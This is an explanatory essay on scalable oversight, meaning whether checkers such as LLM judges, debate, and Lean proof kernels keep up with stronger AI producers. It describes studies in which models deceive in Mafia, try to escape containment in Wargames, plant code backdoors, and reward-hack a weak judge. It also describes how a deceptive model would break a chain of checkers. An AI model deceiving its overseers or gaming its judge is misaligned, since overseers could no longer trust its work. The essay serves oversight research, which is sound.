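| Factual claims | Checkers do well when a source settles the matter, and badly when they would have to notice an omission |
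| AI agents' reports | False accepts rise as tasks get longer and involve more tools |
| Malware | Detectors lose recall against new programs despite updates, and Fred Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus rules out a final fix |
| Steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones) | Checkers do worst of all, because they have to establish that nothing is there |

The view would be confirmed only if recall fell even as people kept improving the checker. If the recall of improved checkers held steady over several generations of code and written proofs, the view would still hold mainly in domains where the checker lacks information or must prove that something is absent.

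## The view that it depends on the domain, and four measured contests

Optimists allow exceptions such as handwritten signatures, and pessimists allow exceptions such as formal proofs. A third group doubts that a general rule explains these exceptions. It thinks that each domain has its own balance between producers and checkers, that growing capability can shift this balance either way, and that only measurement shows which.

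*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) argues this way about AI risks in general. Canale collected reported trends with model size, which point in different directions. In one study, hidden behaviors planted in models survived safety training best in the largest models. In another, which used a lie detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. Most of the comparisons cover only two to five model sizes.

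Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the balance between producer and checker most directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than the supervisor. The researchers had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" (the producer) tries to deceive or escape and a "Guard" (the checker) tries to stop it.

### From win rates to two ratings

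In each game, every model plays as checker against every model as producer. With 15 models, this gives 225 win rates, which fill the whole grid of checkers and producers instead of a single row or diagonal. Engels and colleagues condense them with the Elo system, which chess players use to compare their strength:

1. They record how often each checker beats each producer.
2. They give each model two ratings, *C* for its play as checker and *P* for its play as producer, because a model may be good at hiding things and bad at finding them.
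3. They predict the result of each pairing from the difference between the checker's *C* and the producer's *P*:

   checker's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*P* − *C*)/400)).

4. They adjust all the ratings until the predictions fit the recorded win rates as closely as possible.
5. They plot both ratings against the model's general capability. Their measure of this is its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

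Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a checker that is 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the odds.

### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues expect each rating to follow a curve with three parts as general capability increases. Ratings start at a floor, because models below some level of capability can't play the game at all. Above that level, ratings rise in a straight line until they reach a ceiling, where no model can play any better.

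They tried this out on a counting game. Two players take turns, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played one another. Weak models often broke the rules, stronger ones improved steadily, and the best played perfectly. At that point, the first player always won, because a player who starts by saying only "1" can always reach 6, 11, 16 and 21. In a game that can be played perfectly, the rules therefore decide who wins once both players reach that level, and the slopes only describe how results change before then.

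The slope is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general rating. Suppose a checker with a slope of 0.2 and a producer with a slope of 0.6 are evenly matched in the game. If both gain 400 general points, the checker's rating in the game rises by 80 and the producer's by 240. The producer is then 160 points ahead, and the checker's chance of winning falls from 50% to 1/(1 + 10^0.4), or about 28%. If both gain another 400 general points, it falls to about 14%.

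More generally, if *a* is the checker's slope and *b* the producer's, the checker's advantage changes by (*a* − *b*)*x* when both gain *x* points, and by −*bx* when only the producer does. In the example, a checker that hadn't improved would win about 20% of the time, so improving saved the checker only 8 of the 30 percentage points it would otherwise have lost. Where *b* is close to zero, even a wide capability gap hardly reduces the checker's advantage.

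### Mafia

In the party game Mafia, one player is in the Mafia, and the other five are villagers who don't know which player it is. Each night, the Mafia player eliminates a villager. Each day, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote someone out. The villagers, who are the checkers, win if they vote out the Mafia player. The Mafia player wins by surviving until only one villager is left.

Both ratings rose roughly in line with general capability, but the slope was steeper for the villagers, who act as the checkers, so growth on both sides favored them. The researchers warn that a second Mafia player or special roles such as a doctor could change the slopes. The villagers may also have benefited from outnumbering the Mafia, since any improvement in the model playing them strengthens five players against one.

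Other studies of such games found models better at lying than at catching liars. *WOLF* (2025), a study of the related game Werewolf, reviews experiments in which GPT-4 and other models lied convincingly but detected lies poorly. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used a detector to pick out the Mafia in 35 games between GPT-4o players and 28 games between people. The detector was less accurate on the GPT-4o games. These results are consistent with the slopes, because a model can detect lies poorly even while its detection improves faster than its lying.

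*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) comes closer to a replication, since it scores newer models separately for deceiving and detecting in a smaller version of Mafia. As the deceiver, Claude Opus 4.1 won 15 to 57 games out of 100, depending on which models played the other roles. When the researchers replaced the prompts, the models' new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the old ones. The slopes in Mafia might shift as much under different prompts.

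### Debate

In Debate, two AI debaters (the producers) defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the checker) decides which is correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges.

The rules probably explain the flat slope. A more capable model argues better for both the false answer and the true one, so its gains in persuasiveness largely cancel out. A producer who argues alone faces no opposition, so the result applies only where the checker can get a second, equally capable producer to argue the other side.

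In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed a solution, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer without a critic.

In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

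Pairings of a critic and a judge succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the judge in one of the failed pairings, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it worked without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one.

Every stronger model in the study was better at judging solutions than at producing them, as the optimistic view predicts, but the size of that gap didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped in the three most capable pairings, which is consistent with checkers gaining an advantage as models grow more capable, but five pairings are too few to establish a trend.

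In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI models as judges of a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above guessing. Hearing a single advocate didn't help them.

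Debate had mixed results for the AI judges. When the researchers gave them no prior belief about the topic, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A small judge may need some minimum ability before debate helps it, much like the floor in the Elo curve.

In all these experiments, the debaters followed prompts and had no training against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, added that training. A model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. Without a critic, the model soon began reward hacking, and its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse and the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

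The researchers then trained the same model as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Reward hacking set in sooner with a weaker judge, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

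The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The flat slope in the prompted game is therefore weak evidence about producers trained to win.

### Wargames and Backdoor Code

Wargames is set in a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. One model plays an AI trying to break out, another tries to contain it, and a narrator referees each simulated month. The checkers' ratings rose with general capability, while the producers' stayed nearly flat. Engels and colleagues limited the number of actions and told the narrator to be stricter, hoping that more capable producers would then do better, but the results hardly changed. Because the contest takes place in a story, the producers' flat ratings may reflect the narrator's judgment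 as much as the producers' ability.

Backdoor Code favors the producer as capability grows. The producer adds a backdoor, here meaning a deliberate flaw, to a working program that must still pass hidden tests afterward. The checker tries to detect the flaw. Among the models tested, checkers had higher ratings than producers, but producers' ratings rose steeply with capability while checkers' ratings barely changed. If those trends continued, producers would eventually overtake checkers.

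However, stronger producers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. A backdoor that doesn't work counts as a win for the checker even if the checker noticed nothing. If 20 of 100 attempts work and the checker misses half of those, the producer wins 10 games. If a stronger producer gets 80 attempts to work and the checker still misses half, the producer wins 40. The producer's win rate quadruples, but the checker's recall on working backdoors is 50% both times.

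The steep slope is evidence that the danger is growing, since more working flaws get past the checker. It is weaker evidence that checking is getting harder, and it is little evidence about code review outside games, where reviewers can run the program. The producer would stop gaining once nearly every attempt worked, unless it also started to conceal flaws better.

### Chains of checkers

Engels and colleagues also used the slopes to estimate how well a chain of checkers would perform. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one, much as in Leike's recursive reward modeling. Every check must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each check. Adding more checks narrows the gap in capability between checker and model at each step, but it also adds more steps that can fail.

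For example, suppose both slopes are 1 and the final producer is 400 points above the starting checker in general capability but only equal to it in the game. A direct check succeeds half the time. With two links of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three links, each succeeds 82% of the time but all three succeed only 56% of the time, so two links are best. If a producer beats a checker of the same general capability, a single direct check is best.

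*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives the following success rates for a 400-point gap, with the best number of links for each game:

| Contest | Checker's slope | Producer's slope | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rising, and steeper than the producer's | Rising | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rising | About flat | 51.7% |
| Wargames | Rising | About flat | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |

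A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Wargames has the lowest rate even though its slopes show the checkers gaining, because they start far behind and can still lose most of their games for a long time.

The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without reaching a ceiling and that one link's failure doesn't make another more likely. They also assume that any model that passes its check can be trusted to check the next model. If a model deceived its checker, the chain would fail at that point, and every later verdict would depend on that model.

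### How far the slopes extend

The models in the study date from early 2025 or before. Their general ratings range from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o, a span of 274 points, so the researchers could not observe a gap of 400 points. Current models are well above that range. The later studies of deception games and debate test parts of the pattern, but they don't repeat the four contests with both ratings and a common scale.

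People on Chatbot Arena vote for answers they like, so a model can raise its rating by being agreeable. Engels and colleagues suspect this is why some models did worse in the counting game than their general ratings predicted. General capability can also be a poor guide to a particular skill. In *SocialGym* (2026), which rates ten models on different kinds of games, Gemma 3 4B came second and the larger Gemma 3 12B came last in games where each player makes one choice from a table of payoffs.

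The games may also understate what a determined producer could do, because the researchers only prompted the models to deceive and didn't train them to. Many of the models were proprietary, so the researchers couldn't retrain them.

Even an accurate slope may not stay constant. Canale proves that when the effort needed to keep a model safe has several components that grow at different rates, measurements on small models underestimate how fast the total will grow in large ones. The fastest-growing component may be too small to notice at first, but it may later account for most of the total. Something similar could happen in Backdoor Code if concealment began to improve only in models stronger than those tested.

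## Language models judging answers by reading them

In the four games, a checker could win because the producer failed at something else, such as making a working backdoor. Question answering isolates the checker's judgment better. One model answers a question, another reads the answer and accepts or rejects it, and experimenters score both against an answer key. The checker can't see the key or run an exact check, so the experiment tests whether judgment alone keeps up as producers improve.

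A program can compare thousands of final answers with a key, whereas people spent over 500 hours marking the written mathematics in *Hard2Verify* step by step. But the key covers only the final answer, so if a producer reaches the right number through a faulty argument and the checker rejects the solution, the rejection counts as a false alarm.

### One checker, stronger producers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer questions and check one another's answers, so that every checker was paired with every producer. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks. Eight cover mathematics, three cover reasoning in ordinary language, and one, MMLU-Pro, consists of college-level multiple-choice questions.

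Each model answered every question 64 times. The researchers drew eight of those answers for checking, half right and half wrong where possible. The checker read the question and the answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

Weak producers fail on easy questions too, while strong ones fail mostly on hard ones, so their errors aren't directly comparable. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues measured recall only on questions that every producer got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per question from each producer.

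Most checkers recognized correct answers well, with acceptance rates generally above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest producers. False alarms therefore became rarer as producers improved, but recall, the share of wrong answers that checkers caught, fell by much more than acceptance rates rose. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Recall also fell in the other two subject areas and for nearly every checker.

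Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the disappearance of surface errors. A weak model contradicts itself, makes arithmetic mistakes or stops before reaching an answer. A strong model that overlooks a case early on reasons consistently from that mistake, so its solution is orderly but wrong. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, and the results support their explanation. However, this analysis also relies on a language model judging answers by reading them.

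A fixed checker should lose some recall in any domain, but a drop this large can cancel much of the benefit of a better producer. Suppose the weaker producer gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong. With recall of 68% and 17%, the checker passes 16 wrong answers from the weaker producer and about 17 from the stronger one. People who rely on the accepted answers get about as many errors as before, and those errors are harder to spot. No producer in this study was trying to deceive anyone, so the low recall came from honest mistakes alone.

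The "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which reason at length before giving a verdict, also caught a smaller share of errors when the producer was stronger, though their recall did not fall as low.

### When a stronger checker helps

A better checker recovers some of the loss, but how much depends on the question. Zhou and colleagues rated a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models answered it correctly. They scored checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

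On questions of medium difficulty, models that solved more questions were steadily better checkers, but on hard questions the benefit leveled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics questions and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored about 70% as checkers. The researchers suggest that no model handled these questions well enough for extra ability to help. If so, the plateau may be specific to the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, and later models could check hard questions better.

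A model's score at solving the easiest questions is a poor guide to how well it checks answers to them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these questions, but their scores as checkers differed by about 10 points. A model can solve a problem and still miss a subtle mistake in another model's solution.

Question difficulty mainly affected how often checkers rejected correct answers. Many checkers work out their own answer and compare it with the producer's, so when they get a hard question wrong, they reject correct answers. This can make them less accurate than random guessing. On a question with three options, a checker that has chosen a wrong one rejects every correct answer. If the producer's wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, the checker also accepts half of those, because they match its own. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%. With ten options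 and the same even split, it would reject eight out of nine wrong answers and score about 44%.

Stronger checkers helped little against the strongest producers. GPT-4o was hardly better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering answers from Qwen2.5-72B. On reasoning in ordinary language, both caught fewer than half of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

Filtering helped weaker producers more. On fairly easy mathematics questions, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong from both models, the gap fell to 2.5 points. After checking, a weaker producer can therefore be almost as useful as a stronger one if the checker can see the weaker producer's errors but not the stronger one's.

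### Four measures of the same checker

Other studies measure a checker by how much it improves the answers people end up using, rather than by its recall, and some of their results are more hopeful.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a producer is right on a share *s* of questions, and the checker has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

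gain = (1 − *f*)*s* / ((1 − *f*)*s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)) − *s*.

The gain predicts how much answers improve when someone keeps asking the producer for new ones until the checker accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. The actual improvement matched the prediction more closely as they allowed more attempts.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same quantity, the *generation-verification gap*, which compares a producer's accuracy before and after a checker filters or reweights its answers. The paper also defines a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement a perfect checker could make. Rises from 60% to 80% and from 90% to 95% both give a relative gap of 50%, because each removes half of the errors.

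Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each model gave 128 answers to every mathematics question and then checked them. When the models wrote out their reasoning and scored each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. The plain gap showed no similar trend.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) uses a stricter standard, the share of verdicts that are right, and finds that models are often less accurate at checking than at solving the same tasks. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and often missed a small error in a nearly correct solution.

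All these results could be true of the same models. Suppose an older and a newer model each answer 1,000 questions and check their own answers, with a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong answers caught (recall) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 35 |
| Verdicts that are right | 82% | 87.5% |
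| Accepted answers that are correct | 81.8% | 95.9% |
| Verifier gain | 21.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Relative gap | 55% | 59% |

The newer model catches a smaller share of its errors. It solves 90% of the questions but gives the right verdict on only 87.5% of the answers, so checking looks harder than solving for this model. Its verdicts are still useful because they raise the share of correct answers from 90% to almost 96%. This gain is smaller than the older model's in percentage points but larger as a share of the possible improvement.

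Even if recall had stayed at 70%, the newer model's relative gap would have grown to 64%, because its answers are more often correct. The upward trend that Song and colleagues found therefore shows that self-checking remains useful as models grow, but it is weak evidence that models are getting better at spotting errors.

### When both sides improve

Song and colleagues also had models of different sizes check one another. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when four sizes of Qwen-2 filtered answers to grade-school word problems:

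| Checker | 0.5B producer | 1.5B producer | 7B producer | 72B producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 0.10 | −1.35 | −3.09 |
| 1.5B | 2.36 | 2.78 | 1.55 | 0.67 |
| 7B | 5.06 | 3.79 | 1.97 | 1.04 |
| 72B | 21.60 | 15.14 | 5.30 | 2.28 |

Every producer benefited more from stronger checkers. For a fixed checker, the benefit mostly shrank as the producer grew, and the smallest checker made the largest producer's answers worse.

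When each model checked its own answers, the benefit was 0.64 points for the smallest model and between 1.97 and 2.78 points for the others. When the producer was one size larger than the checker, the benefit was 0.10, 1.55 and 1.04 points. In this family, the benefit persisted as both models grew, but it did not rise steadily. In the older Llama-2 family, the benefit of self-checking by the same method rose from 0.25 points at 7 billion parameters to 3.44 at 70 billion. These results come from one easy benchmark, but they are better evidence of what happens when producers and checkers both improve than results from a fixed checker.

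Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-checking in Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which have had extensive training in reasoning, but some gain in the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suspect that the newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of the older models' answers.

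If that explanation is right, a small gain doesn't prove that a model is bad at checking. The model may have already caught the errors it could recognize before answering, leaving only those it can't. Either way, asking such a model to recheck its answer adds little for the user.

Training on a checker's verdicts can also use up the benefit. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers that each model had produced and then accepted, and repeated the process. Accuracy rose, but the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in small and large models. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models failed to recognize unusual correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

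### Checkers from other model families

The plan to give people an assistant as capable as the producer usually depends on the same model being able to do both jobs. Lu and colleagues tested how well that works with 37 models from seven families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, on nine kinds of task. They compared how models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. They counted a base model and its further-trained version as members of different families.

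The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate checkers overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to similarity. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close two models' solutions to the same problems were. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Among the 108 pairs of models from different families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain.

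Training in reasoning widened the difference between models checking their own answers and checking those of other families. Both Qwen families became better at solving problems, but when the trained models checked their own answers, they accepted more wrong ones and gained less from checking than their base versions had. The trained models, especially Qwen3, became substantially better at checking other families' answers.

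Outside checkers may do better partly because some of the producers they check are weaker. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong producer, whereas the average across other families includes weaker producers, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones. Similarity between checker and producer may also explain part of the steepest drop that Zhou and colleagues reported, because Qwen2.5-72B missed errors by a newer Qwen model but caught more of those by a Llama model. An experiment could separate the effects of producer strength and similarity by comparing equally accurate producers from different families.

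*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own work, and that greater capability could make the bias worse.

Self-preference is harder to notice in work that has no answer key, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks of this kind that its staff do regularly, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. In the next round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard for employees. A model that overrated its own drafts could therefore approve work that an employer would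 not accept from a person.

### Tasks that are easier to check by reading

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on two sets of mathematics problems, sudoku, and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Like sudoku, 3SAT is much quicker to check than to solve. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication, because a model that checks a product by reading it has to redo much of the calculation, and on questions that depend on factual knowledge, because the checker needs the same knowledge as the producer.

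An easy check helps only if the checker can carry it out. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and checking its own solutions added 17 percentage points, almost tripling its accuracy. The 7B version gained nothing from checking, perhaps because it could not reliably apply rules that a short program can apply without error. Larger models in other families also benefited, so on this task greater size helped the checker once it passed a minimum level of ability.

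A better procedure can make the same model a more accurate judge. Song and colleagues asked one 7B model for its verdicts in several ways, and the verdicts agreed only loosely. Keeping only the answers that passed every version of the check improved accuracy further, as long as each version was useful on its own. This probably rejects more correct answers, because each one has more chances to fail. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also finds that models judge more accurately when they have explicit criteria.

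*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several such improvements. Its checker uses a finer scoring scale, evaluates each artifact repeatedly and judges each criterion separately. It achieved the best results to date on agent tasks in programming, robotics and medicine. A checker can therefore improve relative to the producer between generations of models, though this takes more computation for each artifact.

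## Proofs checked by machine

A language model that judges a solution by reading it can overlook a step that is wrong but looks right. A formal proof leaves no step to that kind of judgment. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are so many steps that in practice a computer has to check them. Formalized theorems include the four-color theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres.

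If the check stays sound however capable the producer becomes, people can rely on proofs that no mathematician could have found or even followed. AI systems tested this in 2026, when they wrote formal proofs far faster than people had and found errors in the proof-checking programs.

### From a proof to the kernel

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Its creator, de Moura, illustrates it with a theorem that an AI proved: twice the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1).

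1. The producer states the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The producer proposes a proof by induction. This leaves two goals, the case where *n* is 0 and the step from each number to the next.
3. For 0, both sides are 0. For the step, the producer may assume that 2 × sum(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1). Adding the next number to the sum adds 2(*n* + 1) to the left side, which makes it 2(*n* + 1) + *n*(*n* + 1), or (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), as required.
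4. Lean expands these short commands into a *proof term*, a complete record of every inference, down to the rule of arithmetic behind each rearrangement.
5. The kernel goes through the proof term. It accepts the term only if every inference obeys the rules of Lean's logic and the whole term proves the stated theorem.

If someone uses the same method to try to prove that the list 1, 2, 3 is its own reverse, they end up with a goal that has no proof, and Lean reports an error.

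The software that handles steps 2 to 4 is large and may contain mistakes, and the AI that writes the commands may also make them. These mistakes matter little because they produce a term that the kernel rejects. As de Moura puts it, "You only need to trust the small kernel." The kernel examines the finished term, so it applies the same test whether the term came from a lucky guess, a search through a million failures or an attempt at deception.

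A dishonest producer can also put programs in a Lean project that run while Lean is building the proof and could interfere with the software around the kernel. The Lean manual describes a tool called Comparator that prevents this. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the result as data. The kernel then checks the exported proof outside the sandbox, and Comparator confirms that the theorem is the one the checker asked for.

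### Several kernels instead of one

A *soundness bug* is an error that lets the kernel accept an invalid proof. People who look for such bugs try to get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof. Every statement follows logically from "False", so a producer with one such proof can "prove" any statement.

De Moura made the case for trusting Lean in *Who Watches the Provers?*, a March 2026 essay. Lean doesn't depend on a single kernel, because other programmers have written their own, one in under 5,000 lines. Anyone can export a proof and run it through several kernels, and a false proof would have to pass all of them to be accepted. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a kernel Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, argued earlier for such independent checkers. The paper points out that soundness bugs are rare and usually lie in places the developer tested too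 little because the possible error didn't occur to them, though it may well occur to a second developer.

Lean's developers also run a public contest, the Kernel Arena, which tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

The first test of de Moura's case went well for Lean. An AI-assisted search for soundness bugs found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. But a search that finds nothing shows only that any bugs were too hard for the searcher to find, and AI models have since improved.

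On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a producer could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect anyone who used Comparator.

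The next bug did. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel.

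On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The false proof relied on two separate bugs. The official kernel lacked a check that nanoda performed, and the old version of nanoda lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's bug, and its developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. The release notes from Lean (2026) therefore advised anyone who had to guard against malicious proofs to update both programs.

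Two kernels failing together is less of a coincidence than it seems. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, for unrelated reasons. An accidental error then gets past both about one time in 100 million. But a producer looking for a proof that passes both needs only one, and can keep trying. Separate kernels therefore protect much better against accidents than against a producer searching for flaws. Kumar thinks the timing was accidental but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suspects that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

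More followed in August. OpenAI lent Lean's developers an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, and its internal models later found further errors. The August 21 release notes from Lean (2026) list several fixes, and together with the earlier ones they show how often a second kernel would have helped:

| Fixed by | Soundness bug | Would another check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Hulin's, found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, Comparator was unaffected |
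| July 28 | The one behind the false Collatz disproof | Yes, the current nanoda, but not the week-old one |
| August 1 | Several that OpenAI's security model found | Yes, nanoda caught them all |
| August 21 | One whose false proof nanoda also accepted | Probably, since the developers believe Carneiro's kernel lacks the bug |
| August 21 | One that OpenAI's internal models found and exploited in two ways | Yes, nanoda caught both false proofs |
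| August 21 | A memory error in the software that Lean programs run on | Yes, nanoda doesn't use that software |

No single kernel would have caught all of these false proofs. Carneiro's kernel had the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because that part of it followed the official kernel's design. Kernels that copy a design share its errors, much as language models of the same family share errors. But as far as the developers know, each false proof would have failed at least one up-to-date check.

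If a bug in the kernel lets a false proof through, anyone who kept the file can check it again after the bug is fixed, and the proof will fail. That check comes too late for AI training, where a model gets its reward as soon as the old kernel accepts its proof.

### Fewer features or proven kernels

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, disagrees with de Moura's approach. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He therefore sees storing complete proofs for a second program to check as a heavy burden for a backup that fails when it is needed.

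The OpenAI findings weaken this objection, since nanoda rejected false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura published the first of them two days after Paulson's post. People were looking for bugs at the time, though, so these cases don't show that second kernels often catch errors in everyday use.

Paulson also argues for smaller kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data types (such as lists, where a list is an item followed by a shorter list), and the July bug that let the Collatz disproof through was in how it handles them. Isabelle and related systems instead construct these types from a few basic axioms. The construction is laborious, but a mistake in it can't introduce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have especially small kernels, or Candle, a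 version of HOL Light that has itself been formally verified.

Lean's developers also turned to formal proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels, and one command could recheck a project with all of them. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of False. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts describes something that exists in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False if set theory is free of contradictions.

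This removes programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but the compiler that turns con-leche's source code into a running program can still contain errors. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's too, so a false proof would be unlikely to pass both versions.

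The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof about con-leche. This looks circular, because a soundness bug in that kernel could have let a wrong proof through. But an honest mistake would get through only if it happened to trigger such a bug, and anyone can recheck the proof with the other kernels. Readers still have to trust set theory, the compilers and the hardware.

Producers' growing skill made the kernel less safe for a time in 2026, as pessimists would expect of a fixed check. But AI also found bugs for the developers and helped write the proof about con-leche. A kernel is a fairly small program with a fixed job, so each repair leaves fewer errors to find, as long as new features don't add more.

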